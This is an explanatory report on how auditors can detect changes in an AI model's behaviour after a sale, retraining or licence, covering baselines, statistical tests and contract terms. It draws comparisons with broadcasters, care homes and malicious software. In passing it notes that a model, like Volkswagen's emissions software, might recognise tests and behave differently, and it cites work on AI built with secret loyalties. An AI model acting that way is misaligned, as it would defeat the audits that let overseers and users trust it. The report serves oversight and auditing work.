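# Detecting changes in an AI model's behaviour after it is sold, retrained or licensed to another party

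## What can change when a model passes to another party

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. A handover is any sale, licence or retraining through which another party gains control of a model or a copy of it. Control means being able to change the model's learned numbers, its standing instructions or the way it runs. The model's answers may change after a handover, and nobody has to tell the people who rely on them, so auditors, regulators, customers and journalists have to find out for themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is a particular problem for regulators, who check a model for compliance at the start and assume that the service will keep running the same one.

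### How a model produces an answer

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its vocabulary is fixed; Llama 3, a model from Meta, has 128,256 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. The software that runs the model turns the logits into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

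A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draws are. If z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a model has two candidate tokens whose logits differ by 1, the more likely one comes up 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. An operator can therefore make the model's output more repetitive or more varied by changing the temperature, without changing the model itself.

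A logprob is the logarithm of a token's probability at temperature 1 (about −0.31 for a token with a probability of 73%). Some services return logprobs along with the text. They carry much more information than the text alone because they also show how likely the main alternatives to each token were.

A model's answers are drawn at random, so an unchanged model can answer the same question differently, and one strange answer is weak evidence that anything has changed. The output distribution, which is the probabilities of all the answers the model could give to a prompt, should hold steady, though these probabilities also vary a little. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the logprobs fluctuated around an average. They give two reasons for such fluctuations. A server handles many requests in one batch, which slightly affects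 the arithmetic for each, and successive requests often go to different machines.

### The layers of a deployed model

Customers reach a model through an endpoint, which is one provider's access point for one named model. A controlling party can change any of the components behind the endpoint.

The most basic thing that can change is the model's weights, the learned numbers that, with its architecture, determine what it computes. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, alters the weights, and its effects are hard to confine to one subject. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 on computer code and could then detect the difference in how it continued passages from Wikipedia. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small update to add to them,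 which changes the model much less per training step. On a small model from the Qwen family, Chauvin and colleagues needed 256 steps of LoRA to shift the weights about as far as one step of full fine-tuning did, and LoRA changes were difficult to detect with every method they tried.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every user's message. The operator can change it by editing the text, without training the model. Edits like this led to three incidents in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot on X. Many services also add passages to the prompt from a store of documents, so changing the store can change the answers too.

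Filters screen the user's questions or the model's answers. Routing determines which model receives a request. A provider might send requests to a lighter model at busy hours, or use different variants for different kinds of question, while offering them all under one name.

The serving settings are the choices made in running the model, such as temperature, repetition penalties and numerical precision. Quantisation means storing the weights at lower precision, for instance as 8-bit whole numbers, which saves memory and money but slightly distorts the output distribution. It changes the stored weights but involves no training, and a host can apply it to any copy it runs. Some hosts also watermark text by slightly biasing the choice of tokens, so that they can later recognise the output as theirs. A new graphics chip or a software update can also measurably change the output.

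### Three routes to a new controlling party

A buyer of a whole company or service acquires whatever the company controlled, which may not include the models it uses. Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write code, offered models from OpenAI and others when the rocket and AI company SpaceX bought it in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end the contract under a change-of-control clause, with a proposed cut-off on 12 November. OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It later extended access temporarily and then, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), reached a new agreement that keeps its models available. If the cut-off had gone ahead, a decision by the supplier rather than the new owner would have removed those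 models from Cursor after the sale.

Most of the changes the public could see after the sale were superficial. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the tool became Grok Build on 30 November, with a rewritten interface. It still offered models from several outside companies. The new name and interface are poor evidence of whether the tool's answers changed.

A party can retrain a model without buying it if it has the weights and the right to use them. Sometimes the retrainer announces the change. The search company Perplexity further trained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with openly published weights, and released the result as *R1 1776*. Its model card says the purpose was to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship. It also describes a test on more than a thousand examples in several languages, in which people and other models rated how far the answers evaded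 the question. Perplexity calls the new answers "unbiased", but that is its own claim. Because Perplexity announced the retraining, nobody had to discover that the model had changed or who had changed it.

In March 2026, months before its sale, Cursor launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Accounts differ on who discovered this. VentureBeat credits a developer who routed Cursor's traffic through a program on his own computer and read the model's identifier, whereas The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees. A Cursor employee then said that roughly a quarter of the pretraining, the long first phase of a model's training, came from the base model and that Cursor had done the rest.

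Cursor had permission. Moonshot's public statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, described an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks, a company that hosts models. Composer 2 was therefore retrained under a licence, and the missing disclosure does not indicate a breach.

Other licensees only host a copy of the model, but its behaviour can still change. Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where commercial providers offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven had different output distributions from the weights Meta released. Some differed from Meta's version more than a different model would have.

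A single deal can also combine these routes, as the joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States does. The table lists them separately.

| Route | Weights | System prompt, filters and routing | Serving settings | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the company or service | Yes, if the company owned its model. If it rents one, the supplier keeps control. | Yes, for the service it bought. A supplier may add its own. | All of them for its own model; for a rented one, those that the supplier exposes. | The sale and any new name. If the endpoint survives, its answers before and after. |
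| Retraining by a holder of the weights | Yes, in its own copy. The original stays as it was. | Yes, if it also runs the service. | Yes, if it also runs the service. | A new model, perhaps with no mention of its origin. If the retrainer publishes the weights, anyone can compare them with the original. |
| Licence to host or adapt a copy | The licence sets what is allowed. A host that holds the files can alter them regardless. | Yes, on its own endpoint. | Yes, including quantisation. | The host's answers, side by side with the original's where the original is still available. |

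### What an investigator can reach

How much anyone can find out depends on access, and four levels matter here.

With black-box access, the investigator can only send prompts and read the text of the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much access, because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit and works regardless of the system's internal design. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) stresses the limits of such access, since there are far too many possible inputs to try and the investigator cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. The two positions are compatible, because the first paper treats black-box access as a minimum. For the narrower task of detecting a change, text alone may be more useful than these limits suggest.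 *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a search for prompts at which even tiny changes to a model shift its output sharply, and reports accuracy comparable to that of methods with more access.

The next level is text with logprobs, a kind of grey-box access that each provider can choose whether to offer. Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Only 164 of them (23%) returned logprobs, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

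An investigator with access to the weights, known as white-box access, can run the model without its filters and system prompt and compare the weights directly with those of another version. If a company hands over a file of weights, the investigator still has to establish that the public service runs that file.

Internal records are everything written down about how the company made and ran the model. Casper and colleagues call access to them outside-the-box access and treat it as separate from access to the weights, because a party can have one without the other. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) list items that include the training data and its origins, saved copies of the weights, the system prompts in force at the time, the state of the document store and the routing configuration. Unlike Casper and colleagues, they use "grey-box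 access" to mean access to the logs and prompts of a deployed system, and "white-box access" to cover the training data as well as the weights. It is therefore worth checking what "grey-box access" means in a given audit.

### Four questions, in order

An investigation after a handover has to answer four questions.

1. Did the answers change? The investigator compares current answers with those of a reference, which is an earlier version of the model or the original from which a copy came. The usual tool is a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution.
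2. Which model is running? It may be the reference itself, a retrained descendant or something unrelated.
3. What changed? This means the subjects on which the answers differ and the direction in which they moved, and, if access allows, the layer responsible.
4. Did the new controlling party cause the change?

The order matters because an answer to one question is easily mistaken for an answer to the next. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by adding system prompts of the sort that hosts use to otherwise unchanged models. When used to check identity, the test by Gao and colleagues wrongly indicated a substituted model in 67% of cases, compared with 7% for Wang and colleagues' own method, which compares the software tools a model picks instead of the words it writes. Gao and colleagues' test correctly detected a shift in the output distribution,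 but the added system prompt had caused it, not a change of model.

Showing that the new owner caused a change in the answers is harder still. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an imaginary financial firm whose AI assistant runs on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. If, to extend their example, the firm had changed hands a month earlier and a comparison with saved answers confirmed the shift, the new owner might have rewritten the system prompt. But the supplier might equally have updated the model, a fraudster might have added a document to the assistant's document store, or someone might have poisoned the training examples before the sale.

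Coincidence is also plausible. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, without looking for handovers, and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has roughly a 7% chance of changing in any given month, although the rates varied a lot between providers and the companies confirmed none of the changes. Timing alone would therefore be weak evidence against the new owner. A regulator who sees only the assistant's answers could show that the advice had changed, but would struggle to tell these histories apart. The regulator might be able to do so with dated copies of the system prompt, the edit history of the document store and the supplier's release records.

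## How a change of owner shows in newspapers, broadcasters and care homes, and how it shows in software

Researchers studying other institutions have also had to work out whether a new owner caused an apparent change in conduct. They have done this reasonably well for American television stations and nursing homes, mainly because outsiders were already recording what the stations and homes did before they were sold.

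### Television stations and care homes

Sinclair Broadcast Group owns local US television stations and has a reputation for conservative political coverage. On 1 September 2017 it completed the purchase of 14 stations from Bonten Media Group, ten of which produced their own local news. In *Local News and National Politics*, Martin and McCrain (2019) used the sale to measure how an owner affects news coverage. They collected transcripts of weekday news programmes from 743 stations between June and December 2017. They used a topic model, which sorts text into subjects by the words that tend to occur together, to estimate how much of each 2.5-minute segment concerned local or national politics. To measure political slant, they compared phrases in the national segments with those used by members of Congress.

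Their comparison group was the other stations in the same markets, which had the same audiences and the same events to report. The method, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the comparison stations from the change at the purchased ones:

$$\text{effect}=(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{purchased}}-(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{comparison}}$$

By this measure, the purchased stations increased the share of time they gave to national politics by about three percentage points, or a quarter of the average share. They reduced the share for local politics by about 1.5 points, from an average of 12.6%. Their slant moved to the right by roughly one standard deviation across stations.

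Most of the estimated rightward shift comes from subtracting the change at the comparison stations. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the regression estimates that the comparison stations moved left by 0.021 that autumn, while the purchased stations moved right by only about 0.002. Anyone who had recorded only the purchased stations would have concluded that Sinclair had not changed their slant.

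The study is less conclusive about motive. The stations Sinclair bought did not gain viewers, so it was probably not just giving audiences what they wanted. But coverage of the scandals around President Trump rose about as much as coverage of foreign policy, which is odd if the aim was partisan. Martin and McCrain think cost was at least part of the reason, since an owner can show one national story on all its stations.

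*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) provides the main evidence on care homes. It compares 1,674 American nursing homes that private-equity firms bought in 128 deals with other for-profit homes. Private-equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually sell them within three to seven years. The main outcome was death during a short stay or in the 90 days after it, among 4.2 million patients on Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people.

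In a difference-in-differences model, the estimated increase in deaths was 0.3 percentage points, about 2% of the average rate. However, the homes began admitting healthier patients after the buyouts, which would hide some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues addressed this by using distance to predict which patients went to private-equity homes. Patients tend to pick a home nearby, and whether the nearest private-equity home is closer than the nearest alternative has little to do with how ill they are. With this method, the estimated increase was about 2 percentage points, or 11% of the average.

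The larger figure strictly applies to patients who went to a private-equity home because it was closer, though a further analysis gave a similar average for all patients in the sample. It may not carry over to homes that private-equity firms chose not to buy. Gupta and colleagues also cite an earlier study of five chains in Ohio. That study used a similar distance method and found little decline in quality, but did not look at deaths.

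### What these changes leave behind

Neither study relied on admissions from insiders. Gupta and colleagues found that the hours of nursing assistants, who do most of the hands-on care, fell by 3% per patient-day after a sale, while the homes increased their registered nurses. Ratings in the government's Five Star system also fell, and the homes' cost reports showed interest payments rising by more than 200%. Homes file such figures whoever owns them, so the data cover the periods both before and after a sale.

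Sinclair's takeovers also showed in what happened to staff. Martin and McCrain cite press accounts in which experienced anchors resigned after a takeover, Sinclair quickly replaced managers, and staff complained about the new instructions. Sinclair also changed employment contracts to make leaving harder and more expensive. Its stations had to broadcast "must-run" segments from head office, so internal orders ended up on air. Someone who watched only one station could not have noticed that anchors elsewhere were reading the same script, but the website Deadspin put together clips of them doing so, as The Emory Wheel, a student newspaper, recounts.

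A changed model leaves outsiders much less evidence. Its answers are its published output, but each one goes to a single user and is lost unless somebody saves it. No presenter has to read a new script aloud, and no public archive like Medicare's holds years of comparable figures on thousands of services. There may well be evidence in staff departures, internal messages and training records, but the company holds most of it.

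### Three pieces of software that turned harmful

Ordinary software is a closer comparison, and several transfers of control over it have gone badly. Event-stream was a package of JavaScript code that many other programs included automatically. Red Hat's *Malicious dependencies in the nodejs ecosystem (event-stream)* describes how its original author gave a volunteer access in good faith. On 9 September 2018 the volunteer released a version that depended on a second package containing encrypted code.

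npm, the registry that distributed the package, reports in *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) that the hidden code tried the description of whatever program was using it as a decryption key. Only Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, had the right description. Inside Copay, the code stole the keys to accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Everywhere else it did nothing, so most developers could have run it indefinitely without seeing anything wrong. The timeline in Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting flatmap-stream package, versions* shows that the new maintainer published another version without the second package a week after the malicious release, so anyone who looked only at the latest code would have found it clean.

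Developers discovered the attack by accident. A new version of Node.js, the software that runs such packages, began to print a warning that a popular programming tool was using an outdated encryption function. The tool had no obvious need for encryption. Weeks later a developer, Ayrton Sparling, traced the warning to its source and reported it on 20 November. npm removed the malicious versions on 26 November, eleven weeks after the first one appeared. By then Copay had shipped the code to its users.

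The Great Suspender was a Chrome extension with about two million users that put inactive browser tabs to sleep. Its creator handed it over in June 2020, mentioning a purchase but not naming the buyer. *Malware in open-source web extensions* (McConnell, 2021) gives a first-hand account of what followed. When the new maintainer released an update in October, McConnell looked for a list of changes and found none. The update also did not match the project's published source code, and other users had already pointed out that it loaded a script from an unrelated website.

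The investigators never found out exactly what the script did. When they requested it directly, the server sent them a harmless analytics program. They concluded that the extension was malicious because the website had nothing to do with the analytics project it was imitating. Google removed the extension in February 2021, four months after the update. It took that long partly because people who found the problem uninstalled the extension, considered themselves safe and stopped talking about it.

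People worried about the sale of polyfill.io before anything had gone wrong. The service supplied code that helped old browsers display modern websites, and site owners included it by linking to its address. Funnull, a Chinese company, bought the address in February 2024. ITPro, a technology news site, reports that the creator of the polyfill project told users to remove the service immediately, and that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare set up a copy they could use instead.

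Their concern was justified. In June, Sansec's *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024) showed that the service was sending some phone users to a betting site. The security company found that the code did not activate for a site's administrators and waited if it detected visitor-counting software, presumably to stay out of the statistics. Complaints posted on the project's page soon disappeared.

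The code that Sansec decoded also used chance. On most sites, if a phone user arrived directly or was already browsing the site, the code selected them for redirection with a probability of 10% to 20%, depending on the hour. If the probability is 10% and each page load is independent, the chance of seeing at least one redirection in n loads is

$$1-0.9^{n}$$

A tester would therefore need 29 loads, on the right kind of phone, for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once, so a single clean visit was very weak evidence that the problem was absent.

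It is also unclear who was in control. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* announced sanctions on Funnull and states that Funnull bought a repository of code in 2024 and altered it to redirect visitors to scam and gambling sites. The announcement does not name polyfill.io, although the description fits. SecurityWeek later reported evidence from the security firm Hudson Rock that Funnull was probably a front for an operation that also involved North Korean hackers, so the buyer named in a contract of sale may not be the party in control.

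### Why readable code helped

Once someone suspected one of these programs, they could read its code. npm could state the exact condition under which the event-stream code ran. Sansec could publish the malicious polyfill code with explanatory labels. Users of The Great Suspender could compare the update with the public source, or install a safe version from that source.

Model weights cannot be read this way. A computer can quickly check whether two files of weights are identical, but if they differ, the result is a very long list of small numerical changes, and no single number corresponds to an instruction such as "recommend this product". An investigator who has the files can still learn from them by running experiments on the model to connect numerical changes with changes in its answers. A system prompt is much more like ordinary code. An investigator who obtains the old and new versions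 can compare them line by line and see what the operator altered.

Even with ordinary software, readable code helped only when people could obtain it and someone read it. The script behind The Great Suspender ran from a server that the investigators did not control, so they never captured the harmful version. The customer of a hosted model is in a similar position and sees only the answers the server sends.

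### How different models really are

It is tempting to treat AI models as a special case. Some of the proposed differences hold up better than others.

**Speed and the number of people involved.** One person can edit a system prompt and change the answers for every user within minutes. The new owner of a chain of care homes has to change budgets, rotas and admissions at each home. This separates AI models from older institutions, but other software has worked the same way for years. CNCF's *The Great Suspender* says that Chrome updates extensions automatically, so most active users received the malicious version without doing anything. Polyfill.io's new owner could alter what more than 100,000 websites loaded without asking any of them. Retraining a model takes more time and people than editing its prompt, because somebody has to prepare examples, run the training and check the result.

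An investigator who has a working copy of a model's old version has a large advantage, because they can put the same questions to both versions on the same day. Martin and McCrain could not find out what the Bonten stations would have broadcast that autumn under their previous owner, so they used neighbouring stations as a substitute. The investigator can also choose the questions and keep them fixed, which avoids the problem Gupta and colleagues had with patients. That problem returns if the investigator compares real users' conversations from before and after a sale, because a service that changes hands may attract different users, who ask different things.

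Running the old weights shows what the old model would answer, but not necessarily what users saw, because the service around it may have had a different document store or filters.

**Deleting the old copy.** An owner who holds the only copy of the old model can make this comparison impossible by deleting it. The researchers who studied Sinclair did not depend on it for evidence, because a separate company had recorded the broadcasts, and nursing homes could not delete Medicare's records. In software, complaints about polyfill.io disappeared from the project's page, although someone had archived them, and npm removed the malicious event-stream versions from the registry during its clean-up. It therefore matters whether someone other than the controlling party holds a copy. Anyone can save a model with published weights, but customers who reach a model only through an endpoint can usually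 save only its answers.

**Serving different versions to different people.** A television station broadcasts the same programme to its whole market, so any viewer's recording can serve as evidence. An AI operator, however, can give one group of customers a different system prompt or route their requests to a different model. The feeds of X and TikTok, which also changed hands, pose a related problem because each user sees a different selection. Averages can hide differences between groups outside software too. In the nursing-home study, the relative increase in deaths was about 14% among lower-risk patients and about 8% among higher-risk ones. But software can sort people far more precisely, as polyfill.io did by device, hour and administrator status. An auditor who tests from one account in one country may therefore miss changes that affect other users.

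The best-known example of software that behaves well only under test involves no change of owner. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency sent Volkswagen a notice of violation about software in its diesel cars. According to the notice, the software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure to detect when the car was undergoing an official emissions test. It ran the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

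Repeating the official test would not have revealed the discrepancy, which researchers at West Virginia University found by fitting cars with portable measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. The server behind The Great Suspender also behaved differently when checked, sending a harmless script to anyone who requested it directly. A care home can prepare for an inspection it expects, but software can recognise a test more consistently and change its behaviour faster, and a model might do the same. Questions are harder to recognise as tests if they look like ordinary use and come through ordinary accounts.

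### Staff as a check

Another difference is who has to carry out an order. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the general argument that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, including soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. If AI systems can do this work, a leader needs fewer people to agree, which weakens an important restraint. *AI-Enabled Coups* also warns about secret loyalties, where someone builds a model to serve a particular person's interests without others knowing.

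Their subject is far more extreme than a sale or a licence, but the same reasoning applies on a smaller scale. Sinclair needed anchors to read its scripts. Some resigned, and others objected publicly, which gave reporters something to write about. An operator that has changed a model can deliver the new message millions of times without involving another employee.

One reply is that AI companies also have staff, who prepare the training examples, run the training and test the result. Any of these engineers might refuse or talk to a journalist, and their work leaves logs, saved versions and messages. Cursor's undisclosed use of a Chinese base model is a mild example. After outsiders raised the matter, an employee confirmed how much of the training Cursor had done itself. On this view, the people who build the system now provide the check once provided by the people who deliver the message.

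This is partly true, but the other cases suggest that staff are better at raising the alarm than at stopping a change. Coverage at the stations Sinclair bought shifted within months, even though the company had a record of staff resigning and complaining. Volkswagen had many engineers, but outsiders with measuring equipment exposed its software. At the other extreme, event-stream had a single new maintainer, so nobody inside could object.

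The strength of the check depends on how many people must know about a change and whether they can tell what it is for. Retraining a large model to favour its new owner would probably involve several people, although each might see only part of the work. A single employee with the right permissions could edit the system prompt. The edit history may then be the only record of the change, and it is useful only if that employee cannot erase it.

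## What to save and secure before the handover

No public archive holds a model's past answers, so anyone who wants to compare a model before and after a handover has to record its answers in advance. This record, called the baseline, identifies the version tested, lists the settings used and stores a large sample of answers. A journalist can make one with an ordinary account. A regulator or a large customer may also be able to secure the old version itself, which is much more useful.

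### Making a baseline

The record should identify exactly which model answered. Many services offer a model under both a dated name and a general one. OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07 is a fixed version, but chat-latest, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, points to a version that the company regularly changes. A baseline taken under a name like that can go out of date even without a handover. Several of Anthropic's newer models have no date in their names, so it also helps to save the date and time of every request.

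Developers who build on a model through its API, the interface that other programs use, usually write the system prompt themselves and can save it. In a consumer app, the operator writes the system prompt and may keep it private. It is therefore best to treat the app and the API as two services, each with its own baseline.

The serving settings need the same care, because a provider can withdraw them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. Earlier API versions reject non-default temperatures for Claude 4.7 and later models. Someone who recorded an older Claude model's outputs at temperature 0 could not repeat the test at that setting on its replacement, so at least part of a baseline should use the default settings.

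Nobody knows beforehand what a new owner will change, so the prompts should cover a range of uses. A sensible set includes neutral passages for the model to continue, ordinary tasks taken from real use, and questions about subjects that matter to the new owner, such as its products, competitors and regulators. Each question about the owner's interests needs a control, a similar question about a company or subject with no link to the owner. If answers about the owner's products and other companies' products both become warmer, the model's tone has probably become more positive in general.

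Some prompts should be public so that other people can repeat the test. Others should stay secret so that the operator cannot recognise them and treat them differently, a risk that Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge for their own method. The secret prompts should also look like ordinary requests, because the operator receives every prompt sent to its endpoint and may log it, and a buyer may acquire the logs.

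The investigator then asks each question many times. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and sampled an average of 10 answers to each at temperature 1, cutting each answer off at 50 tokens. With this sample, their test had a median power of 77.4% against quantisation and watermarking. They avoided temperature 0 because it shows only the most likely token at each step, which hides changes in the probabilities of the others.

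A few hundred short answers may be enough to show that something has changed, but measuring a change on one question takes more. Suppose a share p of the answers recommends a certain product, and the investigator wants to detect a shift of d in that share. For 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the number of answers needed from each version is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,p(1-p)}{d^{2}}$$

If half the answers recommend the product, detecting a shift of 20 percentage points takes about 98 answers from each version, and detecting a shift of 10 points takes about 392. Extra answers from the new version cannot make up for a shortage of old ones. With only ten answers in the baseline, only shifts of about 44 points or more would be reliably detectable, even with an unlimited number of new answers.

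The investigator should save whole responses, including refusals and error messages, along with any logprobs and the account and country each request came from. If the endpoint returns text divided into tokens, the tokens are also worth saving, because Gao and colleagues' test was weaker at detecting quantisation and watermarking when they compared answers character by character.

The provider's platform is a poor place to keep this material. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its stored prompts and model evaluation tool to close on 30 November 2026. A copy held by a third party is safer. A hash, which is a short code computed from a file, can later show that nobody has altered the copy.

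### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

A model often gives different answers to the same question even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues sent a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

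The differences come from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. If it kept three digits, 1,000 + 4 would round back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would still leave 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

He shows that the order varies mainly because the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The size of the batch in which the server handles a request depends on how many other people are using the service. The common explanation, that a graphics chip does thousands of sums at once and adds up the results as they arrive, is mostly wrong for language models. When he repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the result was identical every time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide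 which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

He's team wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The job took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with a later version. That version also lets the user fix the random draws, so that answers at higher temperatures repeat exactly.

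Anyone who holds the weights can therefore remove this variation if they also record the chip and software versions, but customers of an endpoint can only measure it. They can collect the baseline in several sessions, on different days and at busy and quiet hours, and compare the sessions using the test they plan to use after the handover. The results show how much the unchanged model's answers can differ between sessions, and a later difference is evidence of a change only if it is clearly larger. If one session stands out, the operator may already have changed something.

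### Three kinds of reference

After the handover, what an investigator can still do depends on what survives of the old version.

| After the handover | Old weights | Old endpoint, still running | Stored answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask new questions | Yes | Until it closes | No |
| Collect more answers to the old questions | Yes | Until it closes | No |
| Obtain logprobs | For every token | If the provider offers them | Only those already saved |
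| Compare the two versions from the inside | Yes, if the new weights are available too | No | No |
| Main danger | The holder deletes the only copy | The operator alters or closes it | The baseline left out the subject that changed |

The main advantage of saving the old weights is that investigators can ask the old version new questions. Investigators with only stored answers have to guess in advance where a change will appear. With the old weights, they can wait until users complain about a particular subject, then write questions on it and put them to both versions. Because they can write the questions after the handover, they also don't have to keep them secret from the operator beforehand.

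To reproduce the old service as well as the old model, the holder also needs the system prompt, filters and document store from before the handover.

An old endpoint includes those layers, but somebody still controls it, possibly the buyer, and it may change while the investigator is using it as the reference. The investigator can check for this by occasionally repeating part of the baseline on the old endpoint and comparing the results with stored answers. Stored answers are therefore worth collecting even where a better reference exists.

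### How long developers keep old versions

Most commercial endpoints eventually close, with or without a sale. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 61, from 30 September to 30 November 2026. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* says the company has historically deprecated most models about a year after release. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed Claude service set their own retirement dates, so a model Anthropic has retired may remain available there for a while, possibly under different serving settings.

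OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews, with exceptions for safety and legal compliance. But it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Versions that customers have fine-tuned on OpenAI's platform shut down with their base model, so a licensee who retrained a model there would lose both on the same day.

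Consumer apps give much less warning. When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, older models disappeared from ChatGPT without notice, although OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o after complaints (Willison, 2025). OpenAI (2026) later gave 15 days' notice, announcing on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February but remain available through the API. Auditors who arrive late may be unable to use a model even before it retires. Under Microsoft's *Model retirements* policy, existing customers can keep using a deprecated model until it retires, but new customers cannot get access.

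Some developers keep the weights after closing the endpoint. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. From the date of the commitment, the promise also covers models with significant internal use. Preserving the weights makes a later comparison possible, but Anthropic would still decide who could run the old model. The company went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model and others can request access through the API, but the company does not promise this for its other models.

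In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays the objection that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights ends with the company, and suggests that Anthropic could arrange for someone else to take over the task. The objection is especially relevant to a sale, because a buyer that absorbed a company with such a promise might argue that the company no longer existed, just when outsiders most needed the old weights.

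### Contract terms that secure a comparison

A customer, licensee or regulator with some bargaining power can ask for more than the standard policies offer. The most valuable term is escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the old version and releases it under agreed conditions. The deposit should include the system prompt, filters, document store and software settings as well as the weights. Before the handover, the third party should run the deposited model and compare its answers with the live service's to confirm that the deposit is genuine. Software escrow usually guards against a supplier going bankrupt, so the agreement also has to include a dispute about changed behaviour as grounds for release. The buyer should have no veto over release.

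A contractual right to notice of changes is useful because providers may not disclose them otherwise. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The clause needs to name each layer of the deployed system, including the system prompt, because an operator who rewrote the prompt could truthfully say that it had not changed "the model".

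Audit access should cover enough requests to repeat the whole baseline, with logprobs, through accounts that the operator cannot tell apart from others, and with the right to publish the results. It should also preserve the technical conditions the test depends on. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This blocked the one-token requests that Chauvin and colleagues relied on there, though such requests still worked on OpenAI's own API.

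Parallel running means keeping the old and new versions available for a time after the handover. OpenAI advises its customers to send typical requests to both models before they switch, and it sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Two or three months would usually be enough time to repeat the baseline tests, notice something odd and write new questions about it.

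All these terms have to bind the buyer. If someone buys a whole company, its contracts usually continue, but if they buy only the model, the contracts may stay with the seller unless the sale transfers them. Journalists and ordinary users will rarely have such a contract, so they will have to rely on stored answers and whatever the law makes public.

### What the law will put on paper

Article 25 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A party takes on the provider's legal duties if it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies it, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. It must then write technical documentation, including a description of the relevant changes, and keep it available to the authorities for ten years. The original provider must supply information and technical access unless it had clearly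 ruled out high-risk use. Most of these duties have yet to take effect. Customers and journalists have no right to read the documentation, and a general chatbot that begins to favour its owner's products would usually fall outside the article.

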